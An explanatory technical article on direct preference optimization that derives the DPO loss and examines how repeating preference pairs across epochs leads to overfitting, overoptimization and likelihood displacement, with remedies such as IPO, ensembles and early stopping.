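# Repeating preference data across epochs and overfitting in direct preference optimization

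## What does direct preference optimization learn from a preference pair?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

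DPO spread quickly among developers of open models. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reported that nine of the ten leading models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard used it at the time. It is less prominent now. In *Lecture 6*, part of a course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, as models that still used DPO in some form, but he regards it as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

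Producing good comparisons takes money or computing time, so the easiest way to extend training is to repeat the comparisons already in the dataset. Whether repetition helps depends on what the model learns from each comparison the first time.

### One pair, two answers

A training pair in direct preference optimization consists of a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y*<sub>w</sub> (the winner) and a rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub> (the loser). Rafailov and colleagues print an example with the same form, though it comes from their evaluation, not their training data. The prompt is to summarize a Reddit post by a man who is about to propose to his girlfriend of almost two years, knows she will accept, and is too nervous to sleep. One summary reports the proposal, the anxiety and the sleeplessness, and includes a question about how to relax. The other has much the same content but is longer and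 ends with a muddled wish to sleep "tonight (and the night before)". OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, picked the shorter summary.

A preference label records which answer was better, but not by how much. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a widely used dataset by having GPT-4 score four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities, including honesty and helpfulness. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned those scores into pairs to train a chat model. They used the answer with the highest average score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. The label is the same whether the two answers' scores were close or far apart.

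### The model before DPO

DPO normally starts from a model that has already been trained to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When Tunstall and colleagues skipped SFT, their model scored 4.76 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4, compared with 7.00 when they included it.

Developers then keep two copies of the SFT model. The reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, stays frozen, while the other copy, π<sub>θ</sub>, is trained by updating its weights, θ. Both assign a probability to an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). These products are tiny, so developers use their natural logarithms. For example, an answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability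 of about 10<sup>−30</sup> and a log probability of about −69.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins with an assumption about how preferences arise. Suppose every answer has a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), a number for its quality that nobody observes directly. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, gives the probability that a labeller picks answer *y*<sub>1</sub> over answer *y*<sub>2</sub>:

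$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

RLHF uses such a reward in a second step. Its aim is a model π that maximizes

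$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset 𝒟 and answers sampled from π. The second term penalizes π for drifting from π<sub>ref</sub>. The KL divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

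This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term, flipping the sign and dividing by β turns it into the minimization of the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) − *r*/β. Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

π\* is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward, and dividing by *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimize equals *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π‖π\*) − log *Z*(*x*), averaged over prompts. *Z*(*x*) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is π\*.

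Computing π\* directly is hopeless, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term β log *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains is the probability of a label in terms of two language models. Putting the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in place of π\* and taking the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the *N* pairs in the dataset, gives the DPO loss. With *s*(*x*, *y*) as shorthand for β log(π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)), and *i* as the number of a pair, it is:

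$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big( s(x_i, y_{w,i}) - s(x_i, y_{l,i}) \big)$$

### Implicit reward, margin and β

The implicit reward of an answer, *s*(*x*, *y*), is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer.

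At the start the two copies are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1, the usual default, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer from −60 to −55 and lowers that of the rejected answer from −62 to −77, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −1.5. The margin is then 2, and the loss on this pair falls to 0.13. If the chosen answer instead drops from −60 to −70 and the rejected one from −62 to −92, the margin and the loss are the same. The loss depends only on the margin, and it keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the margin grows.

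The same arithmetic explains the effect of β. A margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 between the two log-ratios when β is 0.1, but a gap of only 4 when β is 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries. The model can therefore fit the pairs while staying near the reference model if β is large, but it can drift much further if β is small. The loss does not include the KL divergence, and the model writes no answers during training, so researchers have to measure drift separately by sampling from the model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) did this for seven values of β and found that the final KL divergence clearly depended on β.

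The loss also has no term for any answer outside the pair. The same 2024 paper gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. A model that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimizes the loss, but so does a model that puts all its probability on C, which no labeller compared with another answer. A preference pair constrains the relative probabilities of its two answers, and the probabilities of other answers depend on how the network generalizes.

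### Two ways to keep score

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, meaning that the chosen answer has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. It takes little compute to measure on training or held-out pairs because the answers already exist.

Win rate measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to new prompts over answers from another source. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. The reliability of a win rate depends on the judge. On comparisons involving DPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, while the humans agreed with each other 65% of the time. Changing the instructions also moved the DPO summaries' win rate against the same summaries from a rival method from 47% to 54%. A difference of a few points between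 two training runs may therefore not reflect a real difference in quality.

### Epochs, batches and updates

Training processes the dataset in batches of preference pairs. For each batch, the computer calculates the loss and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Each change is called an update, and one full pass over the dataset is called an epoch.

Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with one preference pair each. They used batches of 32, so an epoch takes about 2,000 updates. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) puts the training part of the set at 61,100 pairs, or roughly 1,910 updates. Using the rounded figure, three epochs take 6,000 updates and present each of the 64,000 unique pairs three times, for 192,000 presentations in total.

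The number of updates in an epoch depends on the number of pairs and the batch size. The 2024 study of overoptimization used more pairs, 92,000, but in batches of 128, so its single epoch took only about 720 updates. A second epoch repeats every pair and also doubles the number of updates. To isolate the effect of repetition, a study would have to compare runs with the same number of updates, such as two epochs on 64,000 pairs and one epoch on 128,000 unique pairs, which both take 4,000 updates in batches of 32.

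### Three things called repetition

Seeing the same pair again is what a second epoch means: the same prompt, the same two answers, the same label.

A dataset can also repeat a prompt with different answers. Four ranked answers yield six pairs, and Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs on 63,967 prompts. In their experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues drew six pairs from each of 25,000 opening phrases. With six pairs per prompt, one epoch shows the model each prompt six times and each answer three times, although no pair recurs. The labels do add information here, because an answer in the middle of the ranking wins some of its comparisons and loses others.

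Finally, DPO may reuse prompts from SFT, sometimes along with the chosen answers, and the number of DPO epochs doesn't include this earlier exposure. Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT model for their dialogue data, so they made one by training on the chosen answers, to make the reference model better match the source of the data. The model had therefore already trained on every chosen answer before the first DPO epoch, but not on the rejected ones. Zephyr's SFT and preference data may also overlap, because its SFT data came from UltraChat, and UltraFeedback, its preference dataset, draws about 10,000 of its prompts from UltraChat.

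### Three ways to go wrong

Overfitting means fitting the training pairs in ways that do not carry over to new pairs or prompts. Tunstall and colleagues found that their Zephyr model had almost perfect preference accuracy on its training pairs after one epoch of DPO, and concluded that it was strongly overfitting. To their surprise, its scores on chat tests did not get worse.

Overoptimization occurs when further training improves the objective but makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using the older kind of training, in which a model learns to score well on a separate, imperfect reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2024 summarization experiments. When the model was only loosely constrained to stay close to the reference model, its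 win rate peaked about a quarter of the way through the first epoch, after about 180 updates, and then fell as the KL divergence rose. The decline therefore began before any preference pair had been repeated.

In likelihood displacement, the probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss, as in the second version of the worked example above. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced it in *Unintentional Unalignment* with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. They call displacement benign if the probability shifts to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it shifts to answers with the opposite meaning, as it did here.

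These failures can occur separately. Zephyr overfitted without an apparent loss of quality, and the summarization models got worse without any repeated data. A test for one failure is therefore weak evidence about the others, so a second epoch has to be checked for each.

It is less clear how a second epoch could help, because it adds no new judgements about which answers are better. It can help only if the model still has something to learn from the pairs after the first epoch. Either way, the second epoch adds thousands of updates, which may damage the model.

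## Why does a second pass over the same pairs keep changing the model?

A second epoch changes the model even if it already ranks every training pair correctly, as Zephyr nearly did after one epoch, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the margins grow. The gradient of the loss determines the strength of the updates.

### The weight on each pair

Call the margin of a pair *m*. The loss on that pair is −log σ(*m*), and its derivative with respect to *m* is −σ(−*m*). The reference model is frozen, so it drops out when we differentiate with respect to the weights θ. The gradient of the loss ℓ on one pair is:

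$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

An update moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The factor βσ(−*m*) is the pair's weight in the update. σ(−*m*) is the probability that the implicit rewards give to the opposite label, so a pair counts for more when the model fits it badly. The weight doesn't depend directly on how often training has used the pair, so it is smaller in the second epoch only if the pair's margin has grown.

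The table shows this calculation for β = 0.1. The gap is the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer, so the margin is β times the gap. The weights shown have not been multiplied by β.

| Gap | Margin | Loss | Weight σ(−*m*) | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 6.9 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 49 |

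At a gap of 60, the pair affects the model about 200 times more weakly than at the start, but still in the same direction.

The last column comes from a simplified case. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, tracked the margins of a model that gives one-token answers and trains only its last layer. For a single pair, their equations reduce to d*m*/d*t* = *k*σ(−*m*), where *t* is training time and *k* is a constant. Starting from a margin of zero, the solution is *m* + *e*<sup>*m*</sup> = 1 + *kt*. Once the margin is large, it grows like the logarithm of training time, slowly but without limit. A second epoch doubles the training time, which adds about 0.7 to a margin that reached 2 in the first. At β = 0.1, this widens the gap by about 7 and multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by roughly a thousand.

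In real training, the growth can be slower or faster than described here. Developers usually lower the learning rate as a run goes on, which slows the growth. They also tend to use Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so the updates may shrink less than the weights in the table.

Training on one pair also moves the margins of other pairs. In Im and Li's equations, this effect is proportional to the training pair's weight σ(−*m*), to the overlap between the two pairs' answers, and to the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two prompts. The same equation holds for pairs outside the training set. A second epoch could therefore help, because training pairs that still have a large weight can improve the model's ranking of similar pairs it has never seen.

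The weights also determine which pairs dominate the second epoch. A pair that the model still ranks wrongly, with a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88, more than seven times that of a pair at +2. Some of these wrongly ranked pairs are difficult and informative, while others are mislabeled, and the gradient weights both kinds the same way.

### One label looks unanimous

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the dataset holds many independent labels for this pair. Labels for A push the margin *m* up with weight σ(−*m*), and labels for B push it down with weight σ(*m*). The two balance when 0.8σ(−*m*) = 0.2σ(*m*), so *m* = log 4, or about 1.39. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the general rule that if a share *p* of people prefer A, the expected loss is lowest at a margin of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which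 is finite unless *p* is 0 or 1.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, though, so the observed preference is always unanimous. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) based their criticism of DPO on this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If the single label favors A, the observed share preferring A is 1 and the best margin is infinite. The best policy is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>*e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, so an infinite difference in reward gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. This is true even if the reference model gives B a high probability and a fifth of people prefer it.

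More labels per pair help, but slowly. With 80% support for A, a single label favours A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the optimal margin is infinite either way. Three independent labels all favour A with probability 0.512 and all favour B with probability 0.008, and the optimal margin is still infinite in both cases. In the remaining 48% of cases, the labels split two to one and the optimal margin is 0.69 in favour of the answer with two votes.

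Training for three epochs with one label per pair is different from collecting three labels per pair. Copying every pair in the dataset three times leaves the average loss unchanged for any setting of the model's weights, so the optimum stays the same and the extra epochs can only bring the model closer to it. Asking two more people to label each pair changes the loss function and may move the optimum from an infinite margin to a modest finite one. New pairs on other prompts can also move the optimum, because the same network has to fit them all.

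Pushing the training loss closer to zero eventually raises the loss on new labels. For a pair with 80% agreement, the expected loss on a new person's label falls from 0.69 before training to 0.50 at the ideal margin of 1.39, then rises to 0.82 at a margin of 4 and 1.20 at a margin of 6. At those last two margins, the loss on the one training label keeps falling, to 0.018 and then 0.0025. This is overfitting in the strict sense, even though the model still ranks the pair the way most people would.

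Adding pairs does not fix the problem if their labels never conflict. Azar and colleagues trained a tiny policy, with three possible answers and no prompt, on three labels: A over B, B over C, and A over C. All three margins can grow together without limit. For every β they tried, DPO had converged on always answering A after 18,000 updates. Each update used nine pairs drawn at random from the three, so training used each pair about 54,000 times. A language model trained for two or three passes is nowhere near that point, and the experiment does not show how close it gets to such convergence.

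Conflicting labels limit how large the margins grow. If the third label had been C over A, the preferences would form a cycle. DPO computes each margin by subtracting one answer's score from another's, so, as Wills and colleagues stress, the three margins around a cycle must add up to zero. The loss is then lowest when all three are zero. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, each answer appears in only one comparison, so conflicts can arise only between different prompts that the network treats alike. Zephyr's nearly perfect training accuracy suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can distinguish most of these prompts.

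The reward model in ordinary RLHF has the same infinite optimum, but RLHF suffers less from it. Azar and colleagues attribute this to developers regularizing the reward model and, in practice, underfitting it. The language model then trains against finite rewards, which the KL penalty can counterbalance. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

The argument doesn't fully apply to real runs because it describes the optimum, where the margin is infinite, and training always stops before that. Until then, β limits how far the model drifts, as KL measurements by Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit overfitting.

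### Answers outside the dataset

Even a finite margin would leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>450</sup> possible 100-token answers, but a dataset of 64,000 pairs compares at most 128,000 answers across tens of thousands of prompts.

In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues explain this with linear algebra, using a table with one column for every possible combination of prompt and answer. Each preference pair is a row with +1 in the column of its chosen answer, −1 in the column of its rejected answer, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a row by the vector of log-ratios gives the gap for that pair, and the loss depends on the model only through these gaps. Because the table has far more columns than rows, the log-ratios can change in many ways without changing any gap or the loss. Probabilities must still add up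 to one, but that is only one condition per prompt. Many policies therefore have the same loss, and some of them put much of their probability on answers that no labeller saw.

A second epoch repeats the same pairs, which adds no new restriction on the log-ratios, so the set of equally good policies does not shrink. Each new pair with an uncompared answer would add a restriction. How the extra updates affect unseen answers depends on the network's architecture, its earlier training and the optimizer. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated the risk by training a small recurrent network, which chose among three actions at each step, on a single preference pair. With DPO and each of two related methods, the network ended up giving substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

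This problem can persist even when preferences are not unanimous. Earlier counterexamples assumed unanimous preferences, which require infinite rewards. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved that even with bounded rewards, DPO can fail unless the data cover every policy the model might learn. Formally, the ratio π(*y* | *x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) must stay below some constant for all policies π. With 10<sup>450</sup> possible answers, at least one has a reference probability of 10<sup>−450</sup> or less. A policy that always gave this answer would push the constant to at least 10<sup>450</sup>, which would make the guarantee worthless in practice.

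When coverage is partial, the policy that DPO learns can even have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. RLHF avoids this by sampling answers from the model during training and penalizing the divergence measured on them. Song and colleagues used the same idea in a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty on the model's own samples to the DPO loss.

Putting probability on unseen answers can be useful, because the best answer to a prompt may be missing from the data. Song and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions about how the network generalizes, DPO can find that answer by extrapolating from worse ones. Without such generalization, DPO may raise the probability of poor answers instead. Repeating the pairs provides no evidence about which is happening.

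### Giving the margin a finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed to replace the DPO loss with one that has a finite optimum for each pair. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared error. Writing *h* for the gap and β for the regularization strength (their τ), the loss on a pair is proportional to

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At β = 0.1, IPO's target is a gap of 5. The loss pushes the gap toward 5 from either side, and pushes harder the further away it is. Repeating an isolated pair under IPO therefore brings the gap to 5 and keeps it there, while under DPO the gap would keep growing past 20, 40 and 60.

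β also regains its influence over the optimum. Take two answers that the reference model considers equally likely, with everyone preferring the first. IPO gives the first answer a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

IPO limits the error from a single label but doesn't remove it. If 80% of people prefer an answer and the dataset holds many labels, four fifths of the labels pull the gap toward 5 and the rest pull it toward −5, so it settles at 3. If the dataset holds only one label, and it favors the popular answer, the gap goes to 5. For DPO at the same β, the corresponding gaps are 13.9 and infinity. With either method, new labels are the only way to learn that support is 80%.

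Experiments can use different versions of the IPO loss, which matters when comparing their results. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) write it as (*m* − 1)², where *m* is again β times the gap, so the target gap is 10 when β is 0.1. IPO drifted less than DPO in their runs.

IPO's squared loss does not determine the probabilities of answers missing from the data. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers, only two of which are compared in the data. Any policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of those two minimizes the loss, whatever probability it gives the third. The proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes that the data cover every answer the reference model can give.

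Full coverage gives a unique optimum, but that optimum may rank the answers wrongly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show that IPO favors answers with a higher average chance of beating the answers in the dataset, so the result depends on how often each answer appears. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. A beats both alternatives. But if all three appear equally often, B has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.57 (counting a comparison with itself as 0.5), because it beats C almost every time. If C makes up only a tenth of the answers and A and B split the rest equally, A has the higher average. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, IPO ranks the answers correctly under any sampling.

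Repeating every pair equally often preserves the proportions of the dataset, so it leaves IPO's optimum unchanged. Showing a favoured subset of pairs three times and the rest once moves the optimum, because it changes how often each opposing response appears relative to the others.

### Training an ensemble on separate pairs

Another approach is to trust only what several models have learned independently. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) present a version called Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO) in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They split the preference pairs into equal, disjoint subsets and train one ensemble member on each. The members share a frozen base model and differ only in small sets of added weights, so a second member takes little extra memory.

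To answer a prompt, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any member gives to each answer, then rescales these minimums so that they add up to one. Suppose, ignoring a correction term, that one member gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65. The minimums are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.11, 0.67 and 0.22. B becomes the most likely answer, although neither member gave it the highest probability. If one member has inflated an answer's probability because of a quirk in its own pairs, a lower probability from another member can keep that answer from being chosen.

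Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs data covering only the answers of whichever good policy it is compared with, not those of every possible policy. Their theoretical version also keeps the margins bounded by shifting the DPO loss by an amount that depends on the number of labels. Three wins in three comparisons then count as a win rate of 3/5 instead of 1.

The proof holds for the tabular case, where the model stores a separate probability for every prompt and answer. The data it requires grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible answers, which is infeasible for language. For their language models, Barla and colleagues replaced the count-based shift with a constant of 0.1. With a constant shift, the best margin for a single label is still infinite, so any protection in these experiments must come mainly from the minimum across members. Barla and colleagues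 take the same view, and they found that the size of the shift made little difference.

On UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rate against the starting model levelled off over several epochs once the ensemble was large enough, while DPO's rose and then dropped. Two members were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models, and larger ensembles did worse because each member had fewer pairs to learn from. Three members were enough for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At its best epoch, the Llama ensemble won 76.1% of comparisons, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization.

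These curves compare the methods at equal numbers of epochs, not updates. Barla and colleagues used batches of 64 throughout, so a member trained on a third of the data makes a third as many updates per epoch as the DPO model. Some of PEPO's stability may come from its members making fewer updates.

Sampling exactly from PEPO means drawing an answer from one ensemble member and accepting it with a probability that depends on the others' agreement. The acceptance rate fell toward zero as training continued for more epochs. Members that see different pairs evidently diverge when they repeat them, as one would expect if each were moving in directions that its own data don't constrain.

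The collapse also made exact sampling very slow. A test of 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one graphics processor. Barla and colleagues therefore applied the minimum token by token in their main experiments, which cut the time to about an hour and a quarter. That is still slower than generating from a single DPO model, and PEPO does not produce a single set of weights that a developer could train further.

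### Stopping while the margins are small

Early stopping ends training before the margins become large, without changing the loss. Im and Li analyze this regime most directly. They model the prompts as belonging to *K* concepts, such as personality traits, and give each concept one cluster of examples that fit it and one of examples that do not. They show that with *Q* examples in each cluster and enough separation between concepts, training will, with high probability, reach a point where every training pair has a positive margin no greater than log 3, about 1.1. Until then σ(−*m*) is at least 0.25, so every pair keeps at least half of its initial weight and the margins grow at a fairly steady rate.

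At that moment, the probability of misranking a new pair from the same distribution is at most

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

The bound shrinks extremely slowly as *Q* grows. With a single concept, it excludes nothing until *Q* passes about 5.6 billion, when it drops below 1. Im and Li also derive a tighter version, but the theorem is more useful for the mechanism it describes than for the bound's numerical value. They checked part of that mechanism by training all the weights of Llama-2 on statements from 1 to 16 personas. Margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and test statements, so a diverse dataset may need more training to reach the same margins.

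The theory cannot show whether that training should come from repeated pairs or new ones. Im and Li calculate each update from the whole dataset, so every update in their analysis is also an epoch.

Later work extends the approach but still covers only the early phase of training. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) covers other preference losses and datasets with wrong labels, again while the loss remains within a constant factor of its starting value. Other guarantees assume that the margins are bounded. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that gradient descent converges on the DPO loss for a simple log-linear model whose parameters are kept within a fixed range, and Wills and colleagues clip the scores in their bounds for finite datasets. The plain DPO loss does not limit the margins, so in practice the developer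 has to limit them by stopping training.

The cap in Im and Li's result corresponds to a loss of 0.29 on each pair. Once the average training loss falls below that value, at least some pairs are outside the range where the guarantee applies. Azar and colleagues' argument about β then becomes more relevant with each further pass.

Staying inside the range doesn't guarantee good answers either, because Im and Li prove their bound for one-token answers, and it covers errors in ranking two given answers, not the quality of what the model writes. The best stopping point may also come before training repeats any pair, as it did in the loosely constrained summarization runs of 2024.

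## How soon does the model overfit?

Published results range from overfitting within the first tenth of the first epoch to no overfitting in five epochs. Part of this variation comes from the choice of measure, because loss on held-out pairs, accuracy on those pairs and the quality of the model's answers can each start to worsen at a different time in the same run.

### Decline within a single epoch

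The fullest evidence on timing comes from the 2024 study of overoptimization by Rafailov and colleagues. They used open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT on summaries of Reddit posts, each model was trained for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of summaries. They tried seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). SLiC uses max(0, 1 − *m*), where *m* is the margin, so a pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin reaches 1.

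To measure quality, the researchers had the models summarize 256 held-out posts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between each summary and the human-written one. They randomized the order of the two summaries because language model judges tend to favor one position. They tested the final model and four intermediate checkpoints from each run.

In the loosely constrained runs, the win rate peaked after about 25% of the epoch, or 23,000 pairs. The paper is inconsistent about which runs peaked early. The main text links the early peak to wide KL budgets (small β), while an appendix caption links it to low KL budgets. The main text fits better with the other results, in which larger budgets eventually gave worse models.

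The 25% figure is rough because a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points with 256 comparisons, and a handful of checkpoints cannot locate a peak precisely. The evidence for the early decline itself is stronger, since it recurred across model sizes and loss functions.

The models had also received less training by then than a quarter of an epoch suggests. The learning rate climbed from zero over the first 150 updates, and the summaries were best at around update 180. If the rate stayed constant after the climb, the learning rates for those 180 updates add up to only about a sixth of the total for the run.

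The peak can come sooner still. On dialogue data, Park and colleagues found the highest win rate within the first 10% of an epoch.

### Win rate and distance from the reference model

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against KL divergence. The result was a hump: as the models moved away from the reference model, the win rate first rose and then fell. They fitted the hump with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF:

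$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

*R* is quality, measured here as win rate, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The derivative, *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*, is zero at *d*\* = *e*<sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup>, where *R* peaks at *bd*\*. *R* is 85% of its peak value at half that distance and 61% at twice that distance. On this curve, stopping too early therefore lowers the win rate less than overshooting by the same factor.

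The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fitted them about as well as the formula did. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show that this formula is the right description of it.

The formula doesn't include the number of epochs or updates. If distance from the reference model is what matters, runs that move away from it faster will reach the peak sooner, so the same number of epochs can be too many in one setting and too few in another.

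At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger models, and its win rates were lower and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization.

The choice of loss also mattered. IPO drifted less than DPO and showed little or no decline with the largest model. SLiC behaved much like DPO, which is a little surprising because SLiC, like IPO, has a finite target for the margin. However, IPO reduces a margin that overshoots the target, whereas SLiC only stops increasing it. This might explain IPO's greater resistance to overfitting, but the experiments did not isolate the effect.

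These results cover only one task and one family of fairly weak models. Every run stopped after one epoch, so the results cannot show what a second epoch adds.

### Runs of more than one epoch

Researchers who select a model by its loss on held-out pairs often choose the one from the end of the first epoch. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. In their DPO experiments with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, validation loss was generally lowest at the first epoch. They used three pairs per prompt, so the models had trained on each prompt three times by then. They set β to 0.05, but one run collapsed at that value and they had to raise it to 0.2.

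An early minimum in validation loss is weak evidence that the model's answers then got worse, because the loss can rise while the model still ranks the pairs as most people do. The minimum is also hard to locate if checkpoints are saved only once per epoch. If the first checkpoint has the lowest loss, the true minimum may be well before or some way after it.

Checking the model more than once per epoch can show that different measures peak at different times. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes DPO training for up to three epochs, with a check every half epoch. Held-out loss was lowest and held-out accuracy highest at the end of the first epoch, but validation reward was slightly higher at the halfway point. The researchers suggest that this is because ranking answers and generating them are equivalent in DPO only if training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which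 it does not do with finite data and a large network. They kept the model from the end of the first epoch.

In other runs, answer quality kept improving for longer. Barla and colleagues found that DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback rose for the first few epochs before dropping. They tested models with 7 to 34 billion parameters after every epoch, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge.

One of their epochs takes about 950 updates, more than the whole run in the summarization study. Their models were therefore still improving well past 23,000 pairs, where the loosely constrained Pythia models peaked. All their experiments used a single random seed, so the exact epoch of the peak may vary, but the rise and fall appeared with every base model they tried.

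Barla and colleagues also found that stopping at the lowest evaluation loss would have selected a worse model, and that higher losses went with better win rates. This suggests that the loss started rising before quality started falling. In the half-epoch checks from 2023, however, the reward peaked before the loss reached its minimum, so neither measure can be relied on to give early warning of a change in the other.

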